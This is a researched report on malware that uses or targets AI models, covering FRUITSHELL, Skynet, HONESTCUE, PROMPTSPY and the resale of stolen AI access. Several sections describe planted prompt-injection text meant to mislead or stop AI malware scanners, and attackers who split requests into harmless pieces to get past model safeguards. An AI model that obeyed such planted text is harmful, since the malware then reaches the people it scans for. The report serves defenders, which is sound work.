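GTIG describes FRUITSHELL as a publicly available reverse shell written in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands. Attackers often can't connect directly to a shell on a victim's computer because firewalls block most connections from outside. A reverse shell makes the victim's computer start the connection instead, which most networks allow. The attacker's command-and-control server then sends commands, and the script runs them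 and returns the results. The attacker must first find another way to get the script running.

GTIG labels FRUITSHELL "Observed in operations" but doesn't say who used the script, when or against whom. It also gives no file fingerprints that other analysts could use to check they have the same program. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* calls FRUITSHELL a script for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals use such tools too, and anyone could have downloaded this one, so finding it on a victim's network would reveal little about the attacker.

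The title of Google's table refers to malware with "novel AI capabilities", but FRUITSHELL has none. Recorded Future defines AI malware as software whose development or behaviour depends on a model, but includes FRUITSHELL because its author was aware of models, which doesn't meet that definition. It also puts FRUITSHELL on the second of five levels of AI maturity, above PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, which do call a model. That order makes sense only if the scale measures how far attackers have put an idea into practice, since the other two were experiments.

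### A comment that other attackers copied

The fullest account of the script is *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, Talos. It explains that the text is a two-line comment at the top of the script, which the computer skips when the script runs. In the comment, the malware's author falsely tells AI tools that the script does something harmless. The rest of the script hides its purpose in a more traditional way, by assembling the connection from disguised pieces named after fruit, which presumably gave FRUITSHELL its name.

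Fetterman calls FRUITSHELL the first malware of its kind. The security company Check Point had already said the same of a different program in June 2025. Both may be right, because Check Point seems to have been the first to describe such malware publicly, but FRUITSHELL is probably older, since Talos's samples of it go back to January 2025.

Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. The actors took only the comment from FRUITSHELL, and at least one added it to a much more advanced set of tools.

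The comment may have started out in security training. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one piece of text like it to a named red-team instructor, who teaches people to simulate attacks. The same text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. The article doesn't name the original script, but its description fits FRUITSHELL and is consistent with Recorded Future's view that FRUITSHELL was for penetration testers.

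This copying is weak evidence that the comment works. Adding two lines to a script takes almost no effort, and attackers rarely find out whether the lines made a difference. If a script isn't blocked, they usually can't tell whether a model inspected it, let alone whether the comment changed the model's verdict.

### How a file can influence its own inspection

A reassuring comment may influence a scanner that uses an AI model, though it won't stop a static signature from matching. Such a scanner sends text from the file to the model in the same input as the developer's instructions, such as a request to decide whether the file is malicious. If the attacker's text looks like instructions or trustworthy information, the model may act on it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

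A human analyst who finds such a comment knows that it came from the suspect, but a model may not reliably keep track of this. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of today's models, which process trusted instructions and untrusted content without a dependable boundary between them.

How much harm this does depends on the model's role. If an analyst asks it to explain one function in a program, a misleading answer may only waste some time. If the model alone decides whether a file may enter a company's network, a wrong answer lets the malware in. Some tools also let the model run commands on the analyst's computer. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) raised this as a particular worry, because an attacker who controlled such a model could run commands there as well as hide a file.

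### Check Point's test

Check Point's study examined a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its author named it Skynet. It looked unfinished, because it set up resources it never used and printed the files it collected to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. It also contained a passage instructing any AI model that read it to drop its task and report that the file was clean.

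Check Point Research gave the code to two then-current OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. The passage failed on both models, which continued their analysis and did not give the answer its author wanted. Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the company's analysis system correctly flagged the file as malicious and noted that "the binary attempts a prompt injection attack", which was another sign that the file was malicious.

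The result is encouraging, but it covers only one sample and two models, and Check Point thought the passage was so badly written that it had probably never been close to working. FRUITSHELL's comment describes the script as harmless instead of telling the model to abandon its task, so the test doesn't settle how well the comment would work.

Talos's later research, which draws on 84 samples from four malware families including FRUITSHELL, is less reassuring. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs. This doesn't contradict Check Point, because some of the later malware uses more advanced methods than a single clumsy instruction. FRUITSHELL's comment is one of the simplest examples, so it probably succeeds less often. Google gave no evidence that it had ever misled a scanner.

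If the model's answer were final, a success rate of one in three would easily justify adding two lines of text. But an attacker couldn't rely on it, since the same file would fail about two times in three.

### Text meant to stop the analysis

More recent malware contains text with a different aim, which is to make a model refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. ESET found an example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used to download and install another program in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script included a comment designed to trigger a model's safety rules.

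A model that passed Check Point's test by ignoring an instruction from an untrustworthy source could still fail this one, which requires it to keep working on material that its developers trained it to avoid. A more cautious model might be easier to stop, and stopping it is enough for the attacker if the scanner lets through files that receive no verdict.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a much longer text in a backdoor for Apple computers, which the researchers linked to North Korea with high confidence. The text was meant to make an AI-assisted analysis stop or refuse. When SentinelLABS published its findings, about a month after someone had uploaded the backdoor to VirusTotal, none of the service's static engines detected it. The planted text was probably not the reason, since new malware often escapes scanners for a while. SentinelLABS did not report testing the text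 on a model.

According to SiliconANGLE, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that the criminal group UNC6780 had also planted text in malware, probably to deter AI scanners.

ESET infers from the Ukrainian script that UAC-0099 planned for the possibility that its target's defences included an AI system. The group's checks for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks support this. But adding the comment takes so little effort that UAC-0099 might have done it just in case, without knowing anything about the target's defences.

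### What defenders can do

Fetterman argues that defenders should keep using AI tools but build them to always treat text inside a sample as evidence, not instructions. SentinelLABS gives similar advice and adds that developers should be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model.

A developer can tell the model to ignore any instructions in the file, but this warning is itself text in the same input, and the model may not follow it every time. Rules enforced outside the model are more dependable. For example, an ordinary program can decide what happens after each answer, and the developer can deny the model permission to run commands.

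A scanner could easily keep FRUITSHELL's text from reaching a model by first removing the script's comments, which would not change what the code does. Removing comments would not have worked for Skynet, which stored its passage as data inside the program's code. Programs need much of their data to run, and it often contains useful clues, such as the addresses they contact.

Defenders can also search for the planted text. There is little reason for a harmless script to contain text addressed to an AI scanner, and the nine scripts with FRUITSHELL's exact comment are easy to find without a model. But a search for one wording misses others, and recognising new ones may require a model, so Fetterman's claim that such text is always detectable because it must always be readable is a little too strong. A match also doesn't prove malice, because security companies quote these texts in their articles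 and people who test AI systems keep collections of them.

ESET advises companies to find out what their AI tool inspects, where it fits into their decisions and what happens when it refuses or fails to finish, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology news publisher. ESET also says that no model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. Under that rule, UAC-0099's comment would have drawn attention to the script. The rule also creates extra work, because models refuse or fail on harmless files too.

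ESET recommends cross-checking the answer with other models and human experts. A second model may help less than expected, because it reads the same planted text and could make the same mistake. A different kind of check is better, such as running the file in a sandbox (an isolated computer or simulation where it can do no harm) and watching what it does.

Suppose planted text gets a malicious file past the model 35 per cent of the time, and the sandbox misses 20 per cent of such files, a figure invented for illustration. If the two checks fail independently and the defender blocks any file that either one flags, 0.35 × 0.20, or 7 per cent, of the files get through. Independence is a reasonable assumption for FRUITSHELL because its planted text is a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the script, in a sandbox or anywhere else. The script still has to connect to a server and pass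 whatever comes back to PowerShell, and a sandbox can record both actions.

Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for AI, told Help Net Security that some of these other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than "trying to solve every problem with complex AI models". ESET has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells products with many such layers. The argument is still sound here, since an AI scanner that can be misled by a comment is much less of a problem if other defences also stand between the file and the network.

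Sandboxes can also miss malware. If the attacker's server is off during the test, a reverse shell receives no commands and the sandbox records only a failed connection. Other malware looks for signs that it is in a sandbox and, if it finds them, stops before doing anything suspicious. Skynet had six ways of checking for virtual machines, the simulated computers that analysts often use. These included checking the name of the computer's manufacturer and the address of its network card.

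## HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY, later malware that calls Gemini

In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described two more malware families that call Gemini while they run. HONESTCUE uses Gemini to write a missing part of its code. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the screen. Neither has any known victims.

### HONESTCUE and its missing part

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw samples of HONESTCUE in September 2025, two months before it published its list of five families, but first described the program in February 2026. HONESTCUE is a downloader, a program that fetches another piece of malware from the internet and starts it. To get the code for this, it sends Gemini a written request stored in the program, whereas an ordinary downloader already contains the code.

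Gemini replies with source code in the programming language C#. HONESTCUE compiles it with a legitimate component of Microsoft's .NET platform and runs it in memory. This code downloads the final malware, which the attacker has stored on a file-hosting network such as Discord's. GTIG thought the design was probably meant to get past both network monitoring and file scanners. HONESTCUE's traffic goes to well-known companies, and its file doesn't contain the download routine.

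The code that Gemini writes is not saved to disk, but the malware that code downloads sometimes is, although GTIG wrote that this approach leaves no payload there. GTIG published three of the requests it found. One was for code that saves the download as a temporary file, which a scanner could check, before starting it. Another was for code that keeps everything in memory. The third was only for a program that prints a greeting, so it was probably a test of whether the connection and the compiler worked.

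GTIG compared HONESTCUE to PROMPTFLUX because both use a "just-in-time" technique, in which a model produces code when the malware needs it. But PROMPTFLUX was meant to replace itself with Gemini's output, while HONESTCUE stays the same and uses the output as an additional component. This makes HONESTCUE less fragile. A faulty rewrite of PROMPTFLUX could stop it from making further working copies, but a faulty output makes only one HONESTCUE download fail, and the program can query Gemini again the next time it runs. HONESTCUE is also easier to recognise, since a signature that matches its file will keep matching it.

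Gemini writes new code for HONESTCUE and does not rewrite existing code, a difference some press coverage missed. TechRadar's *AI malware, Gemini lures and more* reported that HONESTCUE had dodged detection by using Gemini to "re-write and execute code during an attack". GTIG described what the design was probably for, but did not report an attack or a successful escape from detection.

HONESTCUE's developer didn't need Gemini's help to write a downloader. The job takes only a few lines of code, and the developer evidently knew how to do it, because the requests to Gemini name the library functions to use. Süleyman Özarslan's description of PROMPTSTEAL as "hardcoding with extra steps" fits HONESTCUE at least as well. Naming the functions also limits how much Gemini's answers can vary.

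HONESTCUE's requests give a model less reason to refuse than those of PROMPTFLUX, which asked for help evading antivirus software. GTIG noted that HONESTCUE's requests are not malicious in themselves and would probably not look malicious to anyone who saw them without the rest of the program. Plenty of legitimate software downloads a file and runs it, for example to install an update, so a model that refused such requests would hinder ordinary programmers. GTIG expects attackers to get around safeguards this way, by asking for harmless-looking pieces and assembling them into something harmful.

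### Who was testing it

GTIG did not connect HONESTCUE with any group it already tracked. It thought one person or a small group was developing the program and had probably got no further than a proof of concept. A single VirusTotal user had submitted the samples, which shared a clear and consistent overall design and often differed only slightly. The developer seems to have been changing the program a little at a time, perhaps to see which versions the antivirus engines caught. The developer had also used Discord to test delivery of the final malware and had submitted Discord bots to VirusTotal, which GTIG took as signs of limited technical sophistication.

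This is good evidence of how many developers there were, but weaker evidence of what they wanted. Researchers also upload test samples to VirusTotal, as they did with PROMPTLOCK, and a hobbyist could have left much the same evidence.

### Google's second description

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group contradicted its own account of HONESTCUE. It wrote that the program modifies itself and prompts Gemini for ways to disguise VBScript code. If this were right, HONESTCUE would work like PROMPTFLUX.

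The February account is more reliable. For it, GTIG examined the samples, explained each step and printed three requests, all of which ask for C# and none of which mentions disguising anything. GTIG also stated that HONESTCUE does not use the model to update itself. The May sentence refers to earlier work in passing and introduces no new samples. It also conflicts with the list beside it, where GTIG put HONESTCUE under "Evasion Payload Generation". VBScript is PROMPTFLUX's language, so the writer most likely mixed up the two programs. Even if HONESTCUE's developer changed the program after February, that wouldn't explain the May sentence, which is presented as a summary of what GTIG had already published.

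### PROMPTSPY and the next tap

PROMPTSPY uses a model for a task that a fixed script does badly. ESET found it in February 2026 and called it the first known Android malware to use generative AI (models that produce text or other content) while running. The word "generative" matters because the security company Dr.Web had recently found Android malware that uses machine learning to recognise advertisements and click on them.

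PROMPTSPY is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a device, and most of it doesn't use AI. Its main purpose is to let the attacker watch and control the victim's phone remotely. It can also intercept the phone's PIN and record the user drawing an unlock pattern. To control the phone, it must first get the victim to turn on Android's Accessibility Service for it. This feature, designed to help people with disabilities, lets an app read the screen and tap on the user's behalf.

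ESET found that PROMPTSPY used Gemini only to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Pinning stops the system from closing an app and the user from easily swiping it away. The taps needed to pin an app differ between manufacturers and Android versions, so malware that presses fixed positions or looks for a particular button often fails on an unfamiliar phone. A model can read the labels on the screen and work out what to press.

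While the victim looks at a loading screen, PROMPTSPY opens the list of recent apps and converts the screen into text that gives the label, type and position of each item. It sends this text to Gemini with the goal and the phone model. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its coordinates. PROMPTSPY performs the action and sends Gemini a description of the new screen. It keeps the earlier exchanges so that Gemini can follow a task with several steps. In ESET's example, Gemini located the malware in the list and returned a long press, predicting that this would open a menu with an option to lock the app.

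The loop continues until Gemini confirms that the app is locked. PROMPTSPY's prompt tells the model to report success only if it can see evidence on the screen. This guards against a false report of success, which language models often give before a task is finished.

Errors matter much less for PROMPTSPY than they would have for PROMPTFLUX, because the model receives the result of each action and can try something else. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, assuming that a wrong tap does no harm and that the attempts are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a model that misreads an unusual menu once may well misread it again.

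PROMPTSPY therefore adapts to the victim's device, which PROMPTSTEAL never did. ESET believes the pinning happens before an operator connects, so that the app is still running when one does. But an operator with remote control could pin the app by hand, so Gemini saves the attacker only a little work on each phone. This would be more useful to a gang with thousands of infected phones of different makes.

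Another of PROMPTSPY's defences does not use a model. It looks for buttons with words such as "Uninstall" in their labels and covers them with invisible rectangles, so the victim's taps have no effect. ESET found that victims could remove the app only by restarting the phone in safe mode, which disables apps the user has installed.

### What Google added in May

Google Threat Intelligence Group re-examined PROMPTSPY in May and concluded that its developers had probably wanted the model to do more than pin an app. The main prompt contains general instructions for operating a phone, and a separate routine adds the goal. The developers could therefore give Gemini a different task without rewriting those instructions.

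ESET had written that the model and the prompt were set in the code and could not be changed. The two accounts are compatible if the goal is stored elsewhere in the program. In that case, the developers could choose another goal for a new version, but an operator could not send one to an already infected phone. GTIG didn't report that operators could send new goals, and neither company described PROMPTSPY pursuing any goal except pinning.

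The evidence therefore doesn't quite support GTIG's presentation of PROMPTSPY as a sign of "a shift toward autonomous attack orchestration". In the behaviour the two companies documented, the model keeps the app open while a person does the spying. The developers built the malware around remote control by a human operator, though they may have hoped to hand more of that work to the model later.

GTIG also found that PROMPTSPY can replay a captured PIN or pattern to get back into a locked phone, and that operators can use Google's notification service to restart the malware on an inactive phone. These abilities may be more useful to a thief than the pinning.

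The operators can also replace PROMPTSPY's Gemini API keys remotely. ESET had noticed that the command-and-control server could send the malware a key. GTIG added that PROMPTSPY starts with built-in credentials, and that operators can later change both the keys and the relay server that carries the remote-control session, without reinstalling anything. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSPY can therefore keep using Gemini after Google cancels its key, as long as the phone can still reach a server the operators control. Google reported that it had disabled the assets associated with the attacker but did not specify what they were.

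### Signs of a campaign in Argentina

ESET found no trace of PROMPTSPY in the data it receives from devices that run its software, and said the malware might be a proof of concept. GTIG didn't report any victims either. But the evidence of criminal intent is better than for HONESTCUE. Someone had set up a website to distribute PROMPTSPY and another that probably imitated Chase Bank. The app was called MorganArg, which ESET took to be short for "Morgan Argentina", and the four samples of its dropper were uploaded to VirusTotal from Argentina on 10 February 2026.

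ESET also found a related Spanish-language trojan (malware disguised as a legitimate app) that imitated the same bank and carried the same developer's digital signature. Its purpose was probably to lead victims to PROMPTSPY. Researchers testing an idea would have had little reason to build all this. An earlier version of PROMPTSPY that did not use Gemini had been uploaded to VirusTotal from Hong Kong on 13 January. The developers had left debugging notes in simplified Chinese, and ESET concluded with medium confidence that they worked in a Chinese-speaking environment.

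The two websites first appeared on 12 and 13 January and were offline by the time ESET analysed the samples, so any campaign that relied on them was probably short. GTIG reported finding no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play, but this is weak evidence about the number of victims, because the attackers used their own website and, according to ESET, never offered the app there. Android's built-in scanner, Play Protect, blocks the known versions by default on phones with Google's services.

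### Code that a model wrote beforehand

Some other malware in Google's 2026 reports contains code that a model wrote before the attack, such as the decoy code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM.

The comments in CANFAIL's source code are strong evidence that a model generated code for it. The model seems to have written them to label its code, and they were never removed. GTIG concluded from them that the attackers had probably asked for a large amount of code that does nothing.

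The evidence that AI wrote the filler code in LONGSTREAM, a downloader, is the amount and type of that code, such as its 32 daylight saving checks. This is weaker evidence than CANFAIL's comments, because a person could have pasted in the same check that many times.

Such decoys may mislead a person or an AI tool that reads the code, and they make the malicious part a smaller share of the file. They don't change that part, so a signature taken from it still works. The filler can also serve as a signature, because few legitimate scripts check the daylight saving setting 32 times.

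COINBAIT, described in GTIG's February report, is a phishing kit (a ready-made fake website for stealing logins) that imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange. Its developers apparently built it with Lovable, a service that makes websites from written descriptions. They left in long, explanatory log messages, which GTIG regarded as another sign of AI-written code.

| Program | What a model supplied | When | Effect of losing access to the model | Known use |
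|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and start other malware | While running | Can't fetch the final malware | Apparently only tests |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes | While running | Can't pin itself with Gemini's help, but remote control still works | No known victims, but signs of a campaign in Argentina |
| CANFAIL | Decoy code | Beforehand | None | Attacks on Ukrainian organisations |
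| LONGSTREAM | Decoy code | Beforehand | None | Attacks on Ukrainian organisations |
| COINBAIT | Probably much of the fake website | Beforehand | None on a finished site | Phishing for cryptocurrency accounts |

In this small group, attackers are known to have used only the three programs that don't need a model during the attack. PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT show that this is not a general rule. In February, GTIG wrote that the experimental techniques had not produced any "revolutionary paradigm shifts", but that it expected more such testing.

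### Later reports and a newer Android trojan

Google Threat Intelligence Group published further reports on attackers' use of AI on 8 September and 16 November 2026. Press accounts of these reports name several newer malicious programs, but none that the attackers built to query an AI model while running on a victim's machine.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer from the criminal group UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP. The group has used it since April 2026 as the successor to SANDCLOCK. Unlike SANDCLOCK, DUSTMAKER tampers with the workspaces of AI programming assistants and carries text meant to mislead AI security tools. It therefore resembles FRUITSHELL and QUIETVAULT more than HONESTCUE.

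Attackers also used an AI assistant to deliver SOMBERMEME, a backdoor linked to North Korea. They changed Claude Code's settings so that starting the assistant triggered a download of the backdoor, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The attack doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

Attackers run most of the models in the two reports from systems they control. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) covers a campaign in which AI agents stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours from a cloud system the attacker had already compromised and was using to run them. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the exploit_agent system, which queries several models, was on an exposed test server. An attacker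 who runs a model this way doesn't have to put an API key or a prompt into a program that defenders may obtain.

Outside Google's reports, at least one newer family does consult a model during an attack. In *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, Arntz (2026) describes RatHat, a trojan that the security company Zimperium analysed. Like PROMPTSPY, it gives an AI service access to the screen's contents and lets it decide where to tap or scroll. Arntz doesn't name the model or give the number of victims.

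RatHat does more than PROMPTSPY with its control of the phone. It turns on a debugging feature meant for app developers and uses it to escape Android's restrictions on ordinary apps. It also puts fake login screens over other apps, mostly financial ones. Arntz writes that RatHat is harder for signature-based and rule-based tools to detect because its attack path varies. That is plausible for a rule that expects a fixed series of taps, but RatHat still has to obtain accessibility access and turn on the debugging feature, whichever buttons the AI presses.

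## How malware that depends on a model is found and cut off

A program that uses an online model needs a key or login that the service accepts, a written request, and a network connection to the service. Defenders can look for all of these, and the program can't use the model if any one is missing. The table shows how the programs described so far get them. It leaves out FRUITSHELL, which never contacts a model.

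| Program | Key or login | Request | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Built in | Built in | Gemini |
| PROMPTSTEAL | About 270 built-in tokens, probably stolen | Built in, encoded in the emailed version | Hugging Face |
| PROMPTLOCK | None, if the attacker runs the model | Built in | A server with an open model |
| QUIETVAULT | The victim's own login | Built in | The victim's AI assistant |
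| HONESTCUE | A Gemini API key | Built in | Gemini |
| PROMPTSPY | Built in, but operators can replace it | General instructions built in, goal added separately | Gemini |

### Searching for keys and requests

In September 2025, SentinelOne researchers Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro presented a way to find such malware by searching for the API keys it has to carry. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format. OpenAI's, for example, contain an encoded identifier. The researchers wrote rules for these formats in YARA, a standard language for specifying patterns in files, and ran them on a year of VirusTotal samples. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys.

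Most of these samples were harmless. According to Paganini, developers had leaked their keys by leaving them in ordinary programs, so a key alone is poor evidence of malice. Cybersecurity News reported that samples with several keys were a better lead. Unlike most ordinary developers, a malware author has a reason to include spare keys, because the provider may cancel one.

The researchers also searched programs for text structured like a prompt, then had a small model judge whether each prompt looked malicious. This is how they found MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or a reverse shell. The Hacker News reported that it came with Python scripts, some of which do the same job as the main Windows program, asking the user to choose between the two kinds of malware. It seems unlikely that anyone would answer that question on a victim's computer, so MalTerminal was probably meant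 for somebody preparing or demonstrating an attack. The files also included FalconShield, a scanner that asks a GPT model whether a Python file is malicious. That would be more useful to a researcher or tester than to most criminals.

MalTerminal contacts an OpenAI interface that the company deprecated in early November 2023, so the researchers concluded that its author probably wrote it before then. It could be newer, since programmers sometimes copy outdated examples. But it uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so it can't be much older.

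The prompt search also turned up tools for finding people, discovering software flaws and adding flaws to code. One tool controlled a phone by analysing its screen, much as PROMPTSPY later did.

Traditional signatures may well fail against code that a model generates at runtime, as Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro say in their talk, but a YARA rule for a key or a prompt is itself a static signature. It works because the malware's author wrote those parts once and every copy contains them.

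The method can miss malware if the author encodes the request, as in the emailed version of PROMPTSTEAL, or has the program collect its key from a server later. HONESTCUE would also be hard to detect because it requests a routine piece of code. A search for keys might find it, but a model used to flag malicious prompts could easily miss it. An analyst would then have to pick it out from thousands of harmless programs that also contain a key.

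### What the model's provider can do

The provider can cancel a key as soon as somebody finds it in a sample, which cuts off every copy of the malware that uses that key. If the attacker stole the key, the owner's legitimate programs stop working too. Attackers can also replace keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group took PROMPTSPY's ability to receive new keys as a sign that its developers had expected defenders to cut it off. Defenders can prevent the replacement by blocking the server that sends the new key.

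Disabling the whole account goes further, because it also stops the holder from creating more keys. Xanthorox, for example, is a toolkit sold on underground forums as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. GTIG also observed that attackers struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones, which gives the companies that run those models considerable power over the attackers.

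Attackers respond by opening more accounts. In May 2026, GTIG reported that UNC6201, a group linked to China, had tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another China-linked group, UNC5673, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling makes losing one account less important and can hide one user's activity among other people's. GTIG suggests providers look for network data associated with these pooling services.

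Google also uses what it learns from attacks to train Gemini to refuse similar requests, and to train classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests. This can work against someone who asks openly for prohibited help. UNC795, a group based in China, used Gemini several days a week, but when it tried to create prohibited capabilities, it set off Google's safety systems and Gemini did not comply.

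A malware author can test a request beforehand and choose innocent wording. PROMPTSPY's prompt gives Gemini a harmless role and asks it to calculate positions on a screen. As with HONESTCUE's requests, a model that refused such requests would also fail people who make them for legitimate reasons, such as testing apps.

Besides the wording of a request, the provider can see whether the same request arrives from many computers, which might reveal a program with a fixed prompt. But a legitimate app also sends the same instructions from every device it runs on, so the provider would need further evidence, such as a sample of the malware, to tell the two apart.

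### What a company can do

A company usually can't read what a program sends to a model over an encrypted connection, but it can see which program on its computers opened the connection. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* advises security teams to watch for suspicious calls to model services and to control outgoing connections from unknown programs. PROMPTFLUX would have been fairly easy to notice this way, because Windows scripts rarely contact Gemini.

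Malware that contacts a model is hard to spot because many ordinary programs now do the same. Suppose a company has 5,000 computers, of which 2,000 use a model service on a normal day, and malware on two others does too. An alert for every computer that contacts a model would produce 2,002 alerts a day, only two of them for malware. Suppose the company instead keeps a list of approved programs and gets alerts only for programs that aren't on it. If 50 computers run harmless unapproved programs that contact a model, there would be 52 alerts a day, including the two for malware. A security team can check that many, but it has to keep the list up to date as employees try new tools.

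Malware can also imitate this traffic without using a model. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found a remote-control trojan that sends its messages to a web address ending in the same path as OpenAI's chat service. Many other providers have copied that path, so it looks familiar to network administrators. The trojan's command-and-control server ran on Tencent's cloud.

The trojan imitated model requests poorly. It sent only a block of encoded text, while a normal request names a model, includes the conversation so far and carries a key. Akamai compared this with traffic to 151 addresses its customers used for model requests, all of which broadly followed the usual format. Akamai recommends flagging requests that lack the expected parts or go to unfamiliar domains. Checking the format requires decrypting employees' web traffic, which many companies don't do. Checking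 the domain is simpler and would have been enough here, unless the company itself used that part of Tencent's cloud.

Neither check would have done much against QUIETVAULT, which used an approved assistant to contact that assistant's usual service. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace, in a laboratory test, used Claude Code to control a compromised computer entirely through Anthropic's address.

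For these cases, a company needs to monitor the AI assistants, as Google Cloud recommends. The log should show which program started the assistant, whether its permission prompts were turned off, and which folders it searched. The log has to be stored where the malware can't alter it, and someone has to review it. QUIETVAULT's attackers needed only a few hours, so a weekly review would have been too late to stop them, though it would have helped the investigation.

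Companies can also block model services on computers that don't need them. This would be easy on most servers and would have left PROMPTSTEAL without any commands. It would have protected QUIETVAULT's victims much less, because ordinary code stole most of their secrets. Developers are also the least able to work without these services. Blocking Hugging Face, for example, would stop engineers from downloading open models from it.

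A company can stop the malware without recognising the AI part. Unit 42 found that ordinary behavioural detection and sandboxes caught the samples that reached its customers.

### The market in stolen access

Attackers who don't want an account in their own name can buy access to somebody else's. Security companies call the theft of such access LLMjacking, a term Sysdig researchers coined in May 2024. Jamie Collier, an adviser at GTIG, said that Google had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but that "a real ecosystem" was now emerging, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

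Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Mandiant, describes how some criminals break into companies' cloud accounts while others run "LLM Mixers", services that combine stolen access and resell it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one such service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a similar legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

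That works out at a little under $2 a call, which suggests long requests to expensive models. Malware's requests are much cheaper. A second Google report, from 16 November, put resale prices at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. At those prices, a full PROMPTLOCK run of about 23,000 tokens would cost between about 0.2 cents and 58 cents, and PROMPTSTEAL's two short requests would cost far less. Attackers using this kind of malware probably want stolen access mainly because the account belongs to someone else and they can replace it.

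LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising the Financial Times, reports that some sellers promise to replace blocked accounts for free and that discounts reach 97 per cent. In a campaign that ran from December 2025 to January 2026, a marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent off, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

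Losses can build up before anyone reacts. Google's reports describe charges of more than $100,000 in a day and totals of up to $1 million. In cases Unit 42 responded to, attackers had connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a CrowdStrike case from May 2026 in which nearly 200,000 requests went through one hijacked account in two minutes before the service's rate limit slowed them.

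Revoking keys still hurts these businesses. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. Techzine reports that the average price of an AI account on the underground market doubled in 2026, which may mean supply isn't keeping up with demand. Sellers who guarantee free replacements also bear a cost each time a provider blocks an account.

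Mandiant's first recommendation is that companies watch for changes to their AI accounts and services. In several of its cases, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers turned them on. A company that doesn't use a model may therefore still be billed for one, and it has less reason to check. An alert when somebody enables a service would arrive before the bill and produce few false alarms.

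In at least one of these intrusions, the attacker also installed a backdoor that used a model to reason through its instructions and then ran commands on the infected machine, according to Google's description, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. The attacker had also used victims' accounts to set up services that gave access to several leading models. If the backdoor reached its model through these services, the victims were paying for the model's use.

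### Local models and attackers' own servers

Attackers can run an open model themselves, so that no provider can refuse a request or cancel a key. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, of running models inside cloud systems it had broken into, using the victims' computing power and avoiding providers' monitoring. That case involves attackers using models for their own work, rather than malware that depends on one.

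PROMPTLOCK, the university prototype, is the clearest documented example of malware built for an open model, but even its model ran on a separate machine in the published experiments. A model good enough for the job is too large to run on many victims' computers.

The memory a model's parameters need, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often compress models to about four bits per parameter, with some loss of quality. The table applies this formula to three models from the earlier sections.

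| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest small model Hortea and colleagues tested, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 GB | 0.75 GB | Working code for one part of a program in 5.1% of attempts |
| gpt-oss-20b, about 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | Ran PROMPTLOCK's attack, with frequent encryption errors |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, about 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | Wrote PROMPTSTEAL's commands, with apparent mistakes in at least one line |

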